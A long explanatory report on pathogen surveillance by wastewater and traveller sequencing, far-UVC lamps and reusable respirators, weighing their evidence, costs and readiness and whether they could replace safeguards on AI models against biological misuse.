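# Are pathogen surveillance, far-UVC light and reusable respirators ready for wide use?

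## The three defences and the main views on them

Pathogen surveillance, far-UVC light and reusable respirators are ways to hold back an outbreak before a vaccine or drug is available. They act at different stages of an outbreak, but in principle none of them requires knowing beforehand which pathogen is coming. That appeals to people who plan for engineered or unfamiliar diseases.

Surveillance here means looking for pathogens in sewage and in samples from air travellers, rather than waiting for sick people to see a doctor. A laboratory can search a sample with PCR, a cheap and sensitive test for one genetic sequence chosen in advance. It can also use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in the sample and so may detect a pathogen that nobody has described. Surveillance gives people more time to respond, though it protects nobody unless they act on it. That time is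 especially valuable early in an outbreak, because cases that double every three days grow about 25-fold in two weeks. HIV is the standard example of a late warning. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the virus had circulated for well over 50 years before its discovery in the 1980s.

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone face mask with replaceable filters. It serves the same purpose as an N95, the disposable respirator that must filter at least 95% of test particles to earn US certification. The one Snyder-Beattie brought to the interview keeps out about 99% of particles, works for six months on one set of filters and can be stored for 20 years. Respirators are meant for use after a warning, since few people will wear one at work for months without a reason. They matter most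 for people who cannot stay at home.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, usually 222, which lamps shine into occupied rooms to inactivate germs. Conventional germicidal lamps use longer wavelengths that damage skin and eyes. Proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that little of it gets through the outermost layer of skin or the tear film. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) calls such lamps a passive defence because they work while people go about their day, even if nobody has noticed an outbreak. They could therefore slow a disease before anyone detects it, and keep working afterwards in rooms where people take off their respirators.

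The three defences belong to a larger plan, which Snyder-Beattie described as a way to gain time until medical treatments arrive.

### Why AI enters the debate

The fear is that AI models will give would-be attackers the expert help they now lack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner cites the safety report on OpenAI's Deep Research tool, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The tool came out in early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. People disagree about how much such help matters, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

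The most direct response is capability limits, which keep dangerous biological help out of users' reach by withholding models, restricting access or refusing requests. Anthropic's recent models show how these limits work on closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, released in June 2026, had filters that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Its November successor, Fable 5.2, also has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with different access rules.

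Downloadable ("open-weight") models are the difficulty, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's filters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag closed ones by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

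Those two lags could be worrying, because Ergo's score equals that of Fable 5, which Anthropic judged too risky to release without safeguards, and Kimi's equals that of the later Fable 5.1. But both indices measure general capability and have no biology scale, so an open model could trail by more or less on the narrow skills that matter here. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, it takes longer than 93 days for a capability to become freely available after it first appears.

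### Are the tools ready?

People often confuse whether the defences work well enough to deserve wide use with whether they could replace capability limits. A city might have good reason to install lamps just to reduce influenza, and still have no reason to think that lamps make model safeguards redundant.

The first argument for deploying these defences now is that they are nearly useless if they arrive late. Snyder-Beattie says the main problem with the US Strategic National Stockpile during COVID-19 was that it held too few N95s to cover essential workers. With a respirator that has a 20-year shelf life, a government loses little by buying years before an emergency. Surveillance also has to be running before the outbreak it is meant to catch. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard (2026) want Congress to write coverage and detection deadlines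 into law, scale up sewage monitoring and metagenomic sequencing, and pay for them through a multiyear trust fund. The defences also bring benefits in ordinary years. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, or some $2,000 per worker, and expects employers to pay for any passive defence that reduces this cost at a reasonable price.

The same paper also supports demanding proof first. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that far-UVC clearly kills germs but that its effect on transmission between people "remains untested", and called for randomised trials and more safety research before lamps go into every building. Esvelt also held that cost-effective protective equipment good enough for a severe pandemic did not yet exist, and called for comfortable powered respirators that would protect even a careless wearer. Three years later, Snyder-Beattie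 considered an ordinary elastomeric respirator sufficient and said that it fits 90% of faces at the first attempt. They probably disagree partly about how much protection is needed, because Esvelt had in mind workers who must trust their equipment enough to turn up during a pandemic that kills 90% of the people it infects.

For whoever holds the budget, "it should work" is a weak reason to equip a whole country, because the money could be spent on other health needs. Waiting for better evidence makes more sense for far-UVC lamps than for the other two defences, because a trial can settle whether lamps prevent infections without a national rollout. Much of the evidence about a surveillance network comes only from running it, and a stockpile of respirators can be fully tested only in an emergency.

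### Could they replace limits on AI models?

A resilience-first strategy treats defences against outbreaks, rather than limits on AI models, as the main answer to AI-assisted biological attack. Toner gives the most careful argument for something like it. Policy can target the frontier, meaning the best models at a given moment, or a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, so governments can keep track of the few developers who can afford it, but matching a level that someone has already reached gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Biological misuse requires only a fixed level of capability, so a ban on access has to cover more and more people and become more invasive, even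 as it becomes less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to prepare defences. Toner favours delaying the release of open models because this lengthens the buffer, and objects only to the hope that nonproliferation could hold indefinitely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restriction more strongly. Resilience was already their overarching approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater in a society that had built no other defences.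 They argue that strict enforcement would require licences for models and controls on open weights, and would burden toolmakers for the crimes of others. They accept that restricted access might help in the short run.

Toner's examples of resilience in biology include disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, though Toner disclaims expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan name DNA-order screening, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts test such controls for gaps. Their biosecurity examples do not include sequencing, far-UVC or respirators, so their case against limits supports these three defences less than it might seem to.

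Most of the people who know the defences best want limits as well. Esvelt's title puts "delay" first, which means restricting access to dangerous information and DNA until reliable protection exists. The paper predates the current worry about chatbots, and its proposals concern research and DNA synthesis rather than AI models, but the same reasoning applies to them. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded, calls "delay, detect, defend" its founding framework. Snyder-Beattie called prevention "Plan A" and said that most of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity budget went to it, including work on guardrails for AI models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to regulate models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability, with safety tests before release. They also want it to build the national monitoring system, because they think prevention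 alone will not remove the risk.

None of these authors, then, proposes to drop capability limits and rely on sequencing, lamps and masks. But the parts of that argument are in circulation, and it deserves a statement in its strongest form:

1. Capability limits leak, so determined attackers will get the help anyway.
2. The three defences work against any pathogen, including one that an AI model helped to design.
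3. Society can have the defences in place before the leaked help leads to an attack.

If all of this holds, the limits add little and society can do without them.

The short gap between closed and open-weight models is good evidence that limits leak, at least for general capability. But a leaky barrier can still be worth having. A delay of three or four months on each new capability lets defenders see what is coming, and some attackers will lack the skill or hardware to run a large open model. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a few months is too little to justify a regime that must grow harsher to keep working. That is a strong objection to controls on open models, but a much weaker one to the safeguards companies already run on closed models, which now place little burden on most users.

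Anthropic's figures suggest that such limits impose only a small burden. The filters on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, although they sometimes caught harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic began with a very broad biology filter because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the blocks on biology by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The remaining burden falls on a fairly small group of researchers, some of whom can now apply for wider access. Anyone who wants to abandon such limits while defences are still being built needs to show a gain from doing so, and the leak alone does not provide one. However, the limits do not restrain someone who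 has downloaded Kimi.

**The defences work against any pathogen.** This view has a sound physical basis. A filter catches particles regardless of the genes inside them, and sequencing reads genetic material whether or not anyone has seen it before. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the plan that Snyder-Beattie described, treats this generality as the whole point of the plan, since nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every possible weapon. According to Snyder-Beattie, a respirator that filters both incoming and outgoing air cuts exposure 100-fold for each wearer, so exposure between two wearers falls 10,000-fold, which should stop even measles.

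But in practice "any pathogen" tends to mean "any pathogen that spreads through indoor air". Respirators do nothing against pathogens in food or drinking water, and lamps do little. Snyder-Beattie's own worst case is a hypothetical mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might persist in soil and plants and infect people from there. Defenders of these measures can reply that respiratory viruses spread fastest and so deserve the first general defence, and that other measures, such as protective gowns and protected buildings, can extend the protection. This is a good reason to start with air, but a difference remains, because an AI model that refuses to help with biological weapons does so whatever the route of infection.

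A related objection is that the defences offer little to the people an attack harms before anyone detects it, unless the release happens to be in a room with working far-UVC lamps. In a thought experiment by Snyder-Beattie, an attacker and a defender each release something into a box with one person inside, and the attacker probably wins. If ten boxes are connected and the attacker infects the first, the defender can save most of the others by building walls. The defences are good at this second task, but with an agent such as anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, there may be no onward spread to prevent.

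Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base their strategy on the idea that a society able to contain outbreaks is a less tempting target. They argue that resilience lowers an adversary's confidence that an attack will spread or bring any advantage. This seems plausible for states, but Esvelt also counts more than a thousand "extremists" and "zealots" among possible adversaries. He says nothing deters the zealots, who want mass death for its own sake.

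**The defences can be ready in time.** Snyder-Beattie thought a crash programme could put the plan in place in about two and a half years, roughly ten times Raschka's 93-day gap. The comparison is crude because builders can start before a dangerous capability appears, and Toner's second way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast such capabilities earlier. But for help with known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer had already begun when OpenAI published its warning about Deep Research. If biology skills have spread to open models at a similar rate to general skills, that buffer has probably run out.

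The other worry is governments' record. Resilience needs legislatures to vote money and many agencies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour it, say the US federal government is bad at this. Defence can also look too expensive. Snyder-Beattie estimated that protecting Americans against smallpox with vaccine cost at least a thousand times as much as an attack might. The reply is that the gap is smaller for general defences, because one respirator protects against many diseases, and that some of these defences need not wait for governments. Snyder-Beattie suggested that a philanthropist could cover Norway for about $50 million. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI progresses very fast. That concession hurts the substitution argument most, because fast progress is when a few extra months of limits would be worth having and also when limits would erode soonest.

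### The facts on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to trade for safety. Much of it, however, turns on matters that evidence could settle:

- How far open models trail closed ones in biology specifically, and how much real help they give a person in a laboratory. A long lag makes limits more useful; a short one strengthens the case for urgent spending on defences.
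- How many people a new pathogen has infected by the time sequencing finds it, and whether officials then act on the result.
- Whether far-UVC lamps reduce infections among people who also meet, eat and travel in places without lamps, at doses that are safe over years.
- Whether essential workers would have a respirator within days of a warning, and would keep it on for whole shifts.
- What share of the danger comes from contagious airborne agents, as against attacks that do their damage at once or by another route. The larger the second share, the less these three defences could replace anything.

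## Can sequencing of wastewater and travellers give early enough warning?

Sequencing can find a new respiratory virus in a big city's sewage, but at today's prices and speeds the warning would probably come after thousands of infections there. It could still give other cities valuable time to prepare. More money and faster laboratories would allow detection after fewer infections. Most US programmes, however, use PCR, which detects only pathogens chosen in advance.

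### Three ways to test a sample

PCR is a cheap and sensitive test for one chosen sequence, and a laboratory can often report the result within two days. But mutation can make a test miss its target, as the research scientist Alessandro Zulli explains in SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, and replacing the test can take months. Scientists identified a new strain of mpox in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August.

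Hybrid capture is broader than PCR but more targeted than metagenomic sequencing. The laboratory adds probes, short pieces of genetic material that stick to matching material from a list of pathogens, and then sequences mainly what the probes catch. Some lists cover about 40 viruses and others more than 3,000. The method can also detect some viruses outside its list, but less reliably.

Metagenomic sequencing doesn't need a list of target pathogens, but nearly all the reads come from something other than the pathogen, mostly bacteria, many of which live in the sewer itself. In *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security say results take several days or more. They also raise a privacy problem, because the method reads any human DNA in the sample.

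### How many infections before a warning?

The cost of metagenomic sequencing depends mainly on relative abundance, the share of all reads that come from a given pathogen. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated RA(1%), a virus's relative abundance in a week when 1% of the population catches it (*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, *The Lancet Microbe*, 2025). They took 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies, estimated how many local people had each of 11 viruses at the time, and fitted a statistical model linking infections to reads. When infections are rare, a virus's relative abundance is proportional to the number of infections.

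They treat a virus as detected once its reads, added up over successive weekly samples, reach a threshold, typically 100. The sequencing needed is then:

weekly reads = threshold ÷ (RA(1%) × percentage of people infected so far)

For SARS-CoV-2, the most favourable study gave an RA(1%) of about 2.4 reads in 10 million. Detecting such a virus by the time 1% of people have had it therefore takes a little over 400 million reads a week, and detecting it at 0.01% takes a hundred times as many. The least favourable study gave an RA(1%) about 600 times smaller. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap.

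Grimm and colleagues then used published prices to calculate the yearly cost of one site. The ranges below run from the most to the least favourable study.

| Virus and method | Detected by 1% infected | Detected by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, metagenomic sequencing | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, metagenomic sequencing | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million–over $1 billion |
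| SARS-CoV-2, hybrid capture | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to detect in wastewater because it spreads through faeces. Hybrid capture, which enriches a sample for a chosen list of viruses, makes SARS-CoV-2 cheap to detect too. It cut the cost of early warning 24- to 29-fold in the two studies that tried it. Its effect on viruses outside the list was erratic. Norovirus's share of the sequencing reads fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other, so a health agency could hardly rely on hybrid capture to detect a new virus.

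Sequencing has become cheaper, and SecureBio Detection, the research group called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until early 2026, has a more recent figure. According to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026), detecting SARS-CoV-2 in a sample of city sewage takes about $1,000 of sequencing when 1 person in 1,000 is infected. At 1 in 10,000, the virus's share of the reads is a tenth as large, so sequencing should cost about $10,000. Doing this every week would cost a site about half a million dollars a year, before staff and sample preparation.

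These figures describe the outbreak on the day of sampling, but it keeps growing while the laboratory works. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold (2^(7/3)) during a seven-day turnaround. A city of a million people with 1,000 infections on the day of sampling would have about 5,000 when the results arrived. With a five-day turnaround it would have about 3,200, and with a three-day turnaround 2,000.

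A programme can make up for the delay by detecting the virus while it is rarer, but this is expensive. In Rice's model for the same group (*NAO Cost Estimate*, 2024), the sequencing needed grows exponentially with the delay, so a seven-day turnaround requires five times as much. By the same formula, sampling once a week instead of continuously increases the amount by only about a quarter. A programme with money to spare should therefore speed up its laboratory before it samples more often. Rice also found that, because the reads vary by chance, a programme probably needs 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing as the simple formula gives to be 95% sure of detecting the virus in time.

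### What the largest US network has found

CASPER, a network of US laboratories that includes SecureBio Detection, does this kind of deep metagenomic sequencing on municipal sewage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sewers at these sites serve 13 million people. The laboratories read about a billion pairs of sequences per sample. The results followed the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and RSV (a common respiratory virus) as measured by PCR and clinical data, which is good evidence that the method can track common viruses.

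Early warning depends on detecting infections while they are still rare. If each read pair counts as one read, a weekly CASPER sample would reach the 100-read threshold for SARS-CoV-2 when about 0.4% of people had been infected, or 4,000 in a city of a million, even with the most favourable RA(1%). Judging by McLaren's newer figure, current methods may do better, and a known virus may need far fewer than 100 reads. In October 2025 CASPER's scientists used several reads to identify measles and show that it came from the circulating virus rather than from a vaccine.

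CASPER's most striking result is the detection of a single measles case in a sewershed (the area that drains to one treatment plant) of more than a million people. SecureBio reported in spring 2026 that the network had detected measles 21 times, but that nobody had counted the monitored sewersheds where measles cases produced no signal. Without that number, it is unclear whether detecting the single case reflects high sensitivity or luck. Even PCR misses cases. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that in Wisconsin in February 2026, the standard PCR test found no measles at the plant that served one of two known patients.

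SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes software that raises alerts for known dangerous pathogens and flags reads with signs of genetic engineering. The check for engineering has had one real success, picking up a harmless engineered virus sequence that came from vaccine research at one of the sites. This is encouraging for detecting engineered threats, but it is little evidence of how well CASPER would recognise an entirely new natural virus.

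Speed is the clearer weakness. CASPER's fastest result, a measles detection in March 2026, took seven days from collecting the sample to telling a local health partner, and most results take longer. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment. AI models already do the first review of flagged reads, which has cut the work for human experts by about 80%. The funding comes largely from philanthropy, mainly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

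### Testing travellers instead

Aircraft sewage can reveal infections that began abroad, and finding viruses in it takes less sequencing than finding them in city sewage. McLaren and colleagues compared pooled waste from aircraft at Boston's Logan airport with sewage from the city's treatment plant. For each of ten groups of human viruses, relative abundance was higher in the aircraft waste, with a median difference of 13-fold and a range of 5.5-fold to 120-fold. This is probably because aircraft waste doesn't pass through miles of bacteria-lined pipe. If so, a new virus should also have a higher relative abundance in aircraft waste, and a 13-fold difference would cut the $1,000 in the earlier example to about $75.

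The study covers only four days in December 2023, at one airport and one plant. A day's flights also carry far fewer people than a city. At 1 infection in 10,000, the sequencing should cost about $750, but a sample might contain no virus. If 3,000 passengers had contributed to it, there would be a 74% chance that none was infected, in which case deeper sequencing could not help. Aircraft waste therefore looks better for finding a virus that is already fairly common among travellers than for catching the first few cases.

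The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance program (TGS) at major airports since 2021. According to the CDC, arriving passengers volunteer to swab their noses, and a laboratory pools some of the swabs and tests them by PCR. If a pool is positive, the laboratory tests the individual swabs and sequences some of the positives. TGS also collects waste from individual aircraft and from the airport stations where lavatory trucks empty their tanks. It tests these samples by PCR too and sequences some of the positives.

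The CDC (2026) announced that more than a million travellers had taken part in the TGS programme by January 2026, and that it had published the first two sequences of influenza H3N2 subclade K seven days before anyone else. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025), in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership*, credit TGS with identifying the Omicron subvariants BA.2 and BA.3 six weeks before they were reported globally. The three authors come from the CDC and the two companies that help run the programme. They report that PCR results take one to two days and whole genomes take up to ten.

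All these finds were new versions of viruses for which TGS was already testing. A truly new pathogen would test negative by PCR, so the sample would not be sequenced. TGS has partly addressed this by using hybrid capture on wastewater, but that method still relies on a preset list of up to 66 viruses. Untargeted sequencing of pooled swabs is a possible remedy. SecureBio Detection has collected more than 16,000 swabs in Boston for this purpose and recovered nearly complete genomes of several cold viruses.

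Testing aircraft waste can detect a variant before it becomes common but after it has arrived. In *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot*, Wade, Ruskey and colleagues (2026) tested 424 samples from transatlantic flights. They found the COVID-19 variant XEC on flights from Britain on 17 September 2024, four weeks before they found it on flights from the United States. XEC was not yet widespread in the US, but the first known US case, a patient in Virginia, dated from July, about two months earlier. The comparison between countries is uncertain because the team had 63 usable sequences from one direction and only 16 from the other.

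Another option is to sample the air in airport halls. In *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, O'Connor (2026) reports that PCR found influenza A in 17% of air samples between October 2023 and August 2024. The results tracked national clinical data closely (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and aircraft wastewater less closely (0.48). SARS-CoV-2 was detected in 98% of samples and did not correlate significantly with the other measures. A test that is almost always positive cannot show whether infections are rising, but sequencing the same samples revealed which variants were present. Hybrid capture found 30 viral species in the air.

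### Would it have caught COVID-19 sooner?

Probably not in Wuhan, according to Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*. They simulated an outbreak person by person and gave each infected person some chance of being picked up by a monitoring system. Their approximate formula is:

cases at detection ≈ d × R₀^g ÷ p

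Here *d* is the number of positives needed to raise an alarm, *R₀* is the number of people each case infects, *g* is the delay measured in generations of infection, and *p* is the chance that the system detects a given case. Delay is an exponent, as in Rice's model, so it does the most harm.

Wuhan had about 3,400 cases when the outbreak was detected. In the simulation, routine testing of hospital patients detected it at about 2,300 cases, three days earlier, while sewage testing detected it at about 4,600, later than the actual detection. The model's timing is reasonably trustworthy, since it predicted when US states would find their first COVID-19 cases with an average error of about a week.

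The result depends largely on the size of Wuhan's sewersheds, which serve about 650,000 people each. The analysis assumes that sewage testing works only once a certain share of the population is infected, so a larger sewershed means more cases before an alarm. Sewage testing would have detected the outbreak first in a sewershed of fewer than 480,000 people, and the global median is only 30,000. CASPER's sites average about 480,000 people, which is roughly the break-even point.

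Deeper sequencing could allow earlier detection, but perhaps not by much. If all 3,400 cases had lived in one sewershed of 650,000 people, about 0.5% of them would have been infected. By Grimm and colleagues' most favourable estimate, detecting the virus at that stage takes some 800 million reads a week, slightly fewer than one CASPER sample provides. Such a programme would have collected the necessary sample at about the same time as Wuhan's doctors detected the outbreak, but a week of laboratory work would have delayed its result until after they had done so.

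This result may not generalise far, because COVID-19 put people in hospital within weeks, and doctors noticed. Monitoring does better against diseases that spread unnoticed for longer: in the same model, sewage testing catches polio when the outbreak is up to 52% smaller, and hospital testing catches HIV 110 weeks earlier. Liu and colleagues also found little benefit from monitoring air travel, but they modelled tests of individual passengers with symptoms, not tests of aircraft sewage. They also looked only at how soon an outbreak would be detected in the city where it began, and a network can still be useful if it detects the virus's arrival in a second country.

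### From a signal to a response

Wastewater testing gave Colorado health officials a few days' notice of a measles outbreak in 2025. *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak* (Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state laboratory found a trace of measles on 9 August in sewage from a plant serving 90,000 people. The county had no known case that year. A second sample, reported two days later, contained far more virus, and officials started planning extra staff for an outbreak. They heard of the first suspected patient on 13 August. Clinics had missed the virus in late July, when three members of the family that probably started the outbreak sought care but their measles tests never went ahead.

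This was close to the ideal case because the test was PCR, the sewershed was small, and officials already knew what to do about measles. With an unknown virus, officials would have no vaccine to recommend and no clinical test to confirm the finding, so their first response would have to rely on general measures such as respirators.

Other signals have come too late or been too vague. *Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak* found that measles virus was in Oregon sewage about ten weeks before the first reported cases in 2024, but scientists analysed the samples only afterwards. Zulli recalls telling health officials about measles detections from an older PCR test that could not distinguish the virus from the vaccine. They answered that this was "not actionable", and Zulli thinks they were right, because a health department must avoid false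 alarms. Sequencing helps because it can identify the strain.

Results often do not reach the officials who would have to act on them. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to local officials, and that some airport results do not routinely go to the nearest city. The CDC and the military run largely separate systems, and laboratories use different methods and reporting formats. For the 2026 World Cup, Georgetown University and the company MedStar Health set up a temporary hub to bring some of this information together. Scientific American's *The World Cup could be a petri dish for disease* describes it as working with wastewater sites, genomics laboratories and local health departments. Reuters' *Health experts to screen US wastewater for disease outbreaks during World Cup* (2026) reported that the plan was to monitor sewage and internet chatter for the US and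 Canadian host cities. The hub can help during the tournament, but not with a pandemic that starts after it closes.

### The money

According to Adalja and colleagues, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 to 2025. This paid for about 1,500 sites, covering about 45% of the US population, and for the airport programme. Funding fell to $155 million in fiscal year 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 is $70 million. Adalja and colleagues want it restored to $360 million a year.

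Broad sequencing could be cheap. A state-funded programme in Houston tests sewage for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per sewershed, or $52 million for 1,000 sewersheds.

However, this price may be for sequencing that targets known viruses, not the untargeted sequencing that "metagenomic" suggests. Adalja and colleagues do not name the programme, but their description fits TexWEB, a network that *Wastewater pandemic preparedness* traces to an institute created by the Texas legislature and housed at a university in Houston. Prakash, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, persistence, and rising prevalence of oncogenic viruses revealed by wastewater metagenomics*, explain that TexWEB uses hybrid capture, with probes for more than 3,000 human and animal viruses. If this is the $500 method, $52 million would buy excellent coverage of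 known viruses but much weaker protection against an unknown one. At McLaren's price, untargeted sequencing deep enough to detect SARS-CoV-2 at 1 infection in 1,000 would cost about $104 million a year on the same schedule, still less than a third of what the CDC used to spend. The $104 million covers only the sequencing.

Congress has yet to settle the 2027 figure. In October the physician Jeremy Faust wrote that Congress had rejected the administration's plan to shrink and reorganise the health department the previous year and would clearly do so again (Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*). By mid-November the Senate's appropriations committee had released its own health bill (KFF (2026), in *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*), but that bill is not law. Rejecting the president's request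 would not be enough to save the network, because most of the CDC's surveillance money, even in 2026, came from emergency funds that Congress had approved earlier. Once those run out, the sites will need a regular budget, which they have never had.

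## Does far-UVC light prevent infections, and is it safe?

Far-UVC lamps inactivate germs in the air of occupied rooms, and studies so far have found little harm to skin or eyes at permitted doses. But nobody has yet shown that the lamps prevent infections. The only trial to report a large drop in infections used lamps in just two care homes, which were not chosen at random. Results from a better trial do not appear to have been published.

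### From light to cleaner air

Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which mostly damages a virus's genetic material directly. At 222 nanometres, the virus's proteins absorb much more of the energy and probably pass some of it to the genetic material beside them, which then breaks or bonds to the protein. Proteins in skin and eyes also absorb this light strongly, so it stops near the surface. It can still penetrate bacteria and viruses because they are so small (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018, *Far-UVC light*).

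Engineers compare air cleaners by equivalent air changes per hour, the rate of fresh-air ventilation that would remove live germs as fast as the device does. For a lamp in a room where the air mixes well:

equivalent air changes per hour = germ susceptibility × light intensity × 3,600

Susceptibility is measured in square centimetres per millijoule (cm²/mJ), intensity is measured in millijoules per square centimetre per second, and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour.

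Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, hung four lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff empty soiled mouse cages. The bedding releases mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people, into the air. The lamps' modelled average intensity was 0.00082 mJ/cm² per second (0.82 microwatts per square centimetre, or µW/cm²). In a small test chamber the virus had a susceptibility of 2.36, so the lamps should provide 2.36 × 0.00082 × 3,600, or about 7 air changes an hour. Influenza had a susceptibility of about 20, so the same lamps should provide about 59 air changes an hour against it.

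The share of live virus left in the air when the lamps are on is the ventilation rate divided by the sum of the ventilation rate and the lamps' equivalent rate. Fans supplied 36 air changes an hour, but the air mixed so badly that the effective rate may have been as low as 3.6. If so, the lamps, which are equivalent to 7 air changes an hour, should leave 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 7), or 34%, of the virus, a reduction of 66%.

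The measured reduction was 99.8% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 99.9%), based on 20 air samples taken over four months, with the lamps on in some weeks and off in others. The lamps would have to provide 1,480 air changes an hour to remove that much virus if the effective ventilation was 3.6 air changes an hour, and 14,800 if it was 36. Even the lower figure is about 200 times what the chamber tests predict.

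Buonanno and colleagues suspect that chamber tests underestimate susceptibility, perhaps because particles tumble more in a real room. They also do not know how much light the sampled virus received. The sampler stood on a shelf 2.1 metres up, near the ceiling lamps, so it may have collected virus exposed to more light than average.

Other estimates also vary widely. An earlier test with airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber gave 184 air changes an hour, again far more than the light intensity could explain. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (Kaufman, 2026) modelled one lamp in a 30-square-metre room, using chamber-based susceptibilities for 25 bacteria and viruses. The median was 11.6 air changes an hour, with a range from 0.4 to 44. The lamps clearly inactivate airborne germs, but a buyer should plan on the lower estimates until someone explains the higher ones.

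### How much light is safe?

Two sets of exposure limits are in use. ICNIRP, an international commission on radiation safety, recommends a limit of 23 mJ/cm² a day, which the Danish trial described below followed. ACGIH, an American association of workplace-safety specialists, recommends much higher limits for workers, about seven times higher for the eye. The last column of the table applies the formula above to mouse norovirus, assuming that light fills the room evenly at the permitted intensity.

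| Limit | Dose over eight hours | Steady intensity | Air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP | 23 mJ/cm² | 0.8 µW/cm² | 7 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 160 mJ/cm² | 5.5 µW/cm² | 47 |
| ACGIH, skin | 480 mJ/cm² | 16.6 µW/cm² | 141 |

Far-UVC works less well than this in real rooms, because installers have to keep the brightest occupied spot within the exposure limit, and the rest of the room is dimmer. At the brightest spot in the Columbia room, the eight-hour dose at head height would be about 80 mJ/cm² based on measurements, or 140 based on a computer model. Both doses are within the American limits but three to six times the international (ICNIRP) limit, so the 99.8% result may not apply in countries that follow ICNIRP.

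The evidence on skin is fairly reassuring. Buonanno and colleagues cite a study that exposed mice to far-UVC for 66 weeks and found no skin cancer or other abnormality. For eyes, they cite a one-year observational study of people who worked under the lamps, and a simulated-office study in which the light caused no irritation. These studies make quick or obvious harm unlikely, but a year is too short to rule out harm from decades of exposure. The results apply only to lamps with a filter that removes longer, more harmful wavelengths. The Danish trial adds almost nothing on safety, because its team discarded the questionnaires about harms as too poor in quality.

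Ozone is a less direct risk. Light below 242 nanometres splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with vapours such as limonene, a common fragrance, and can produce fine particles.

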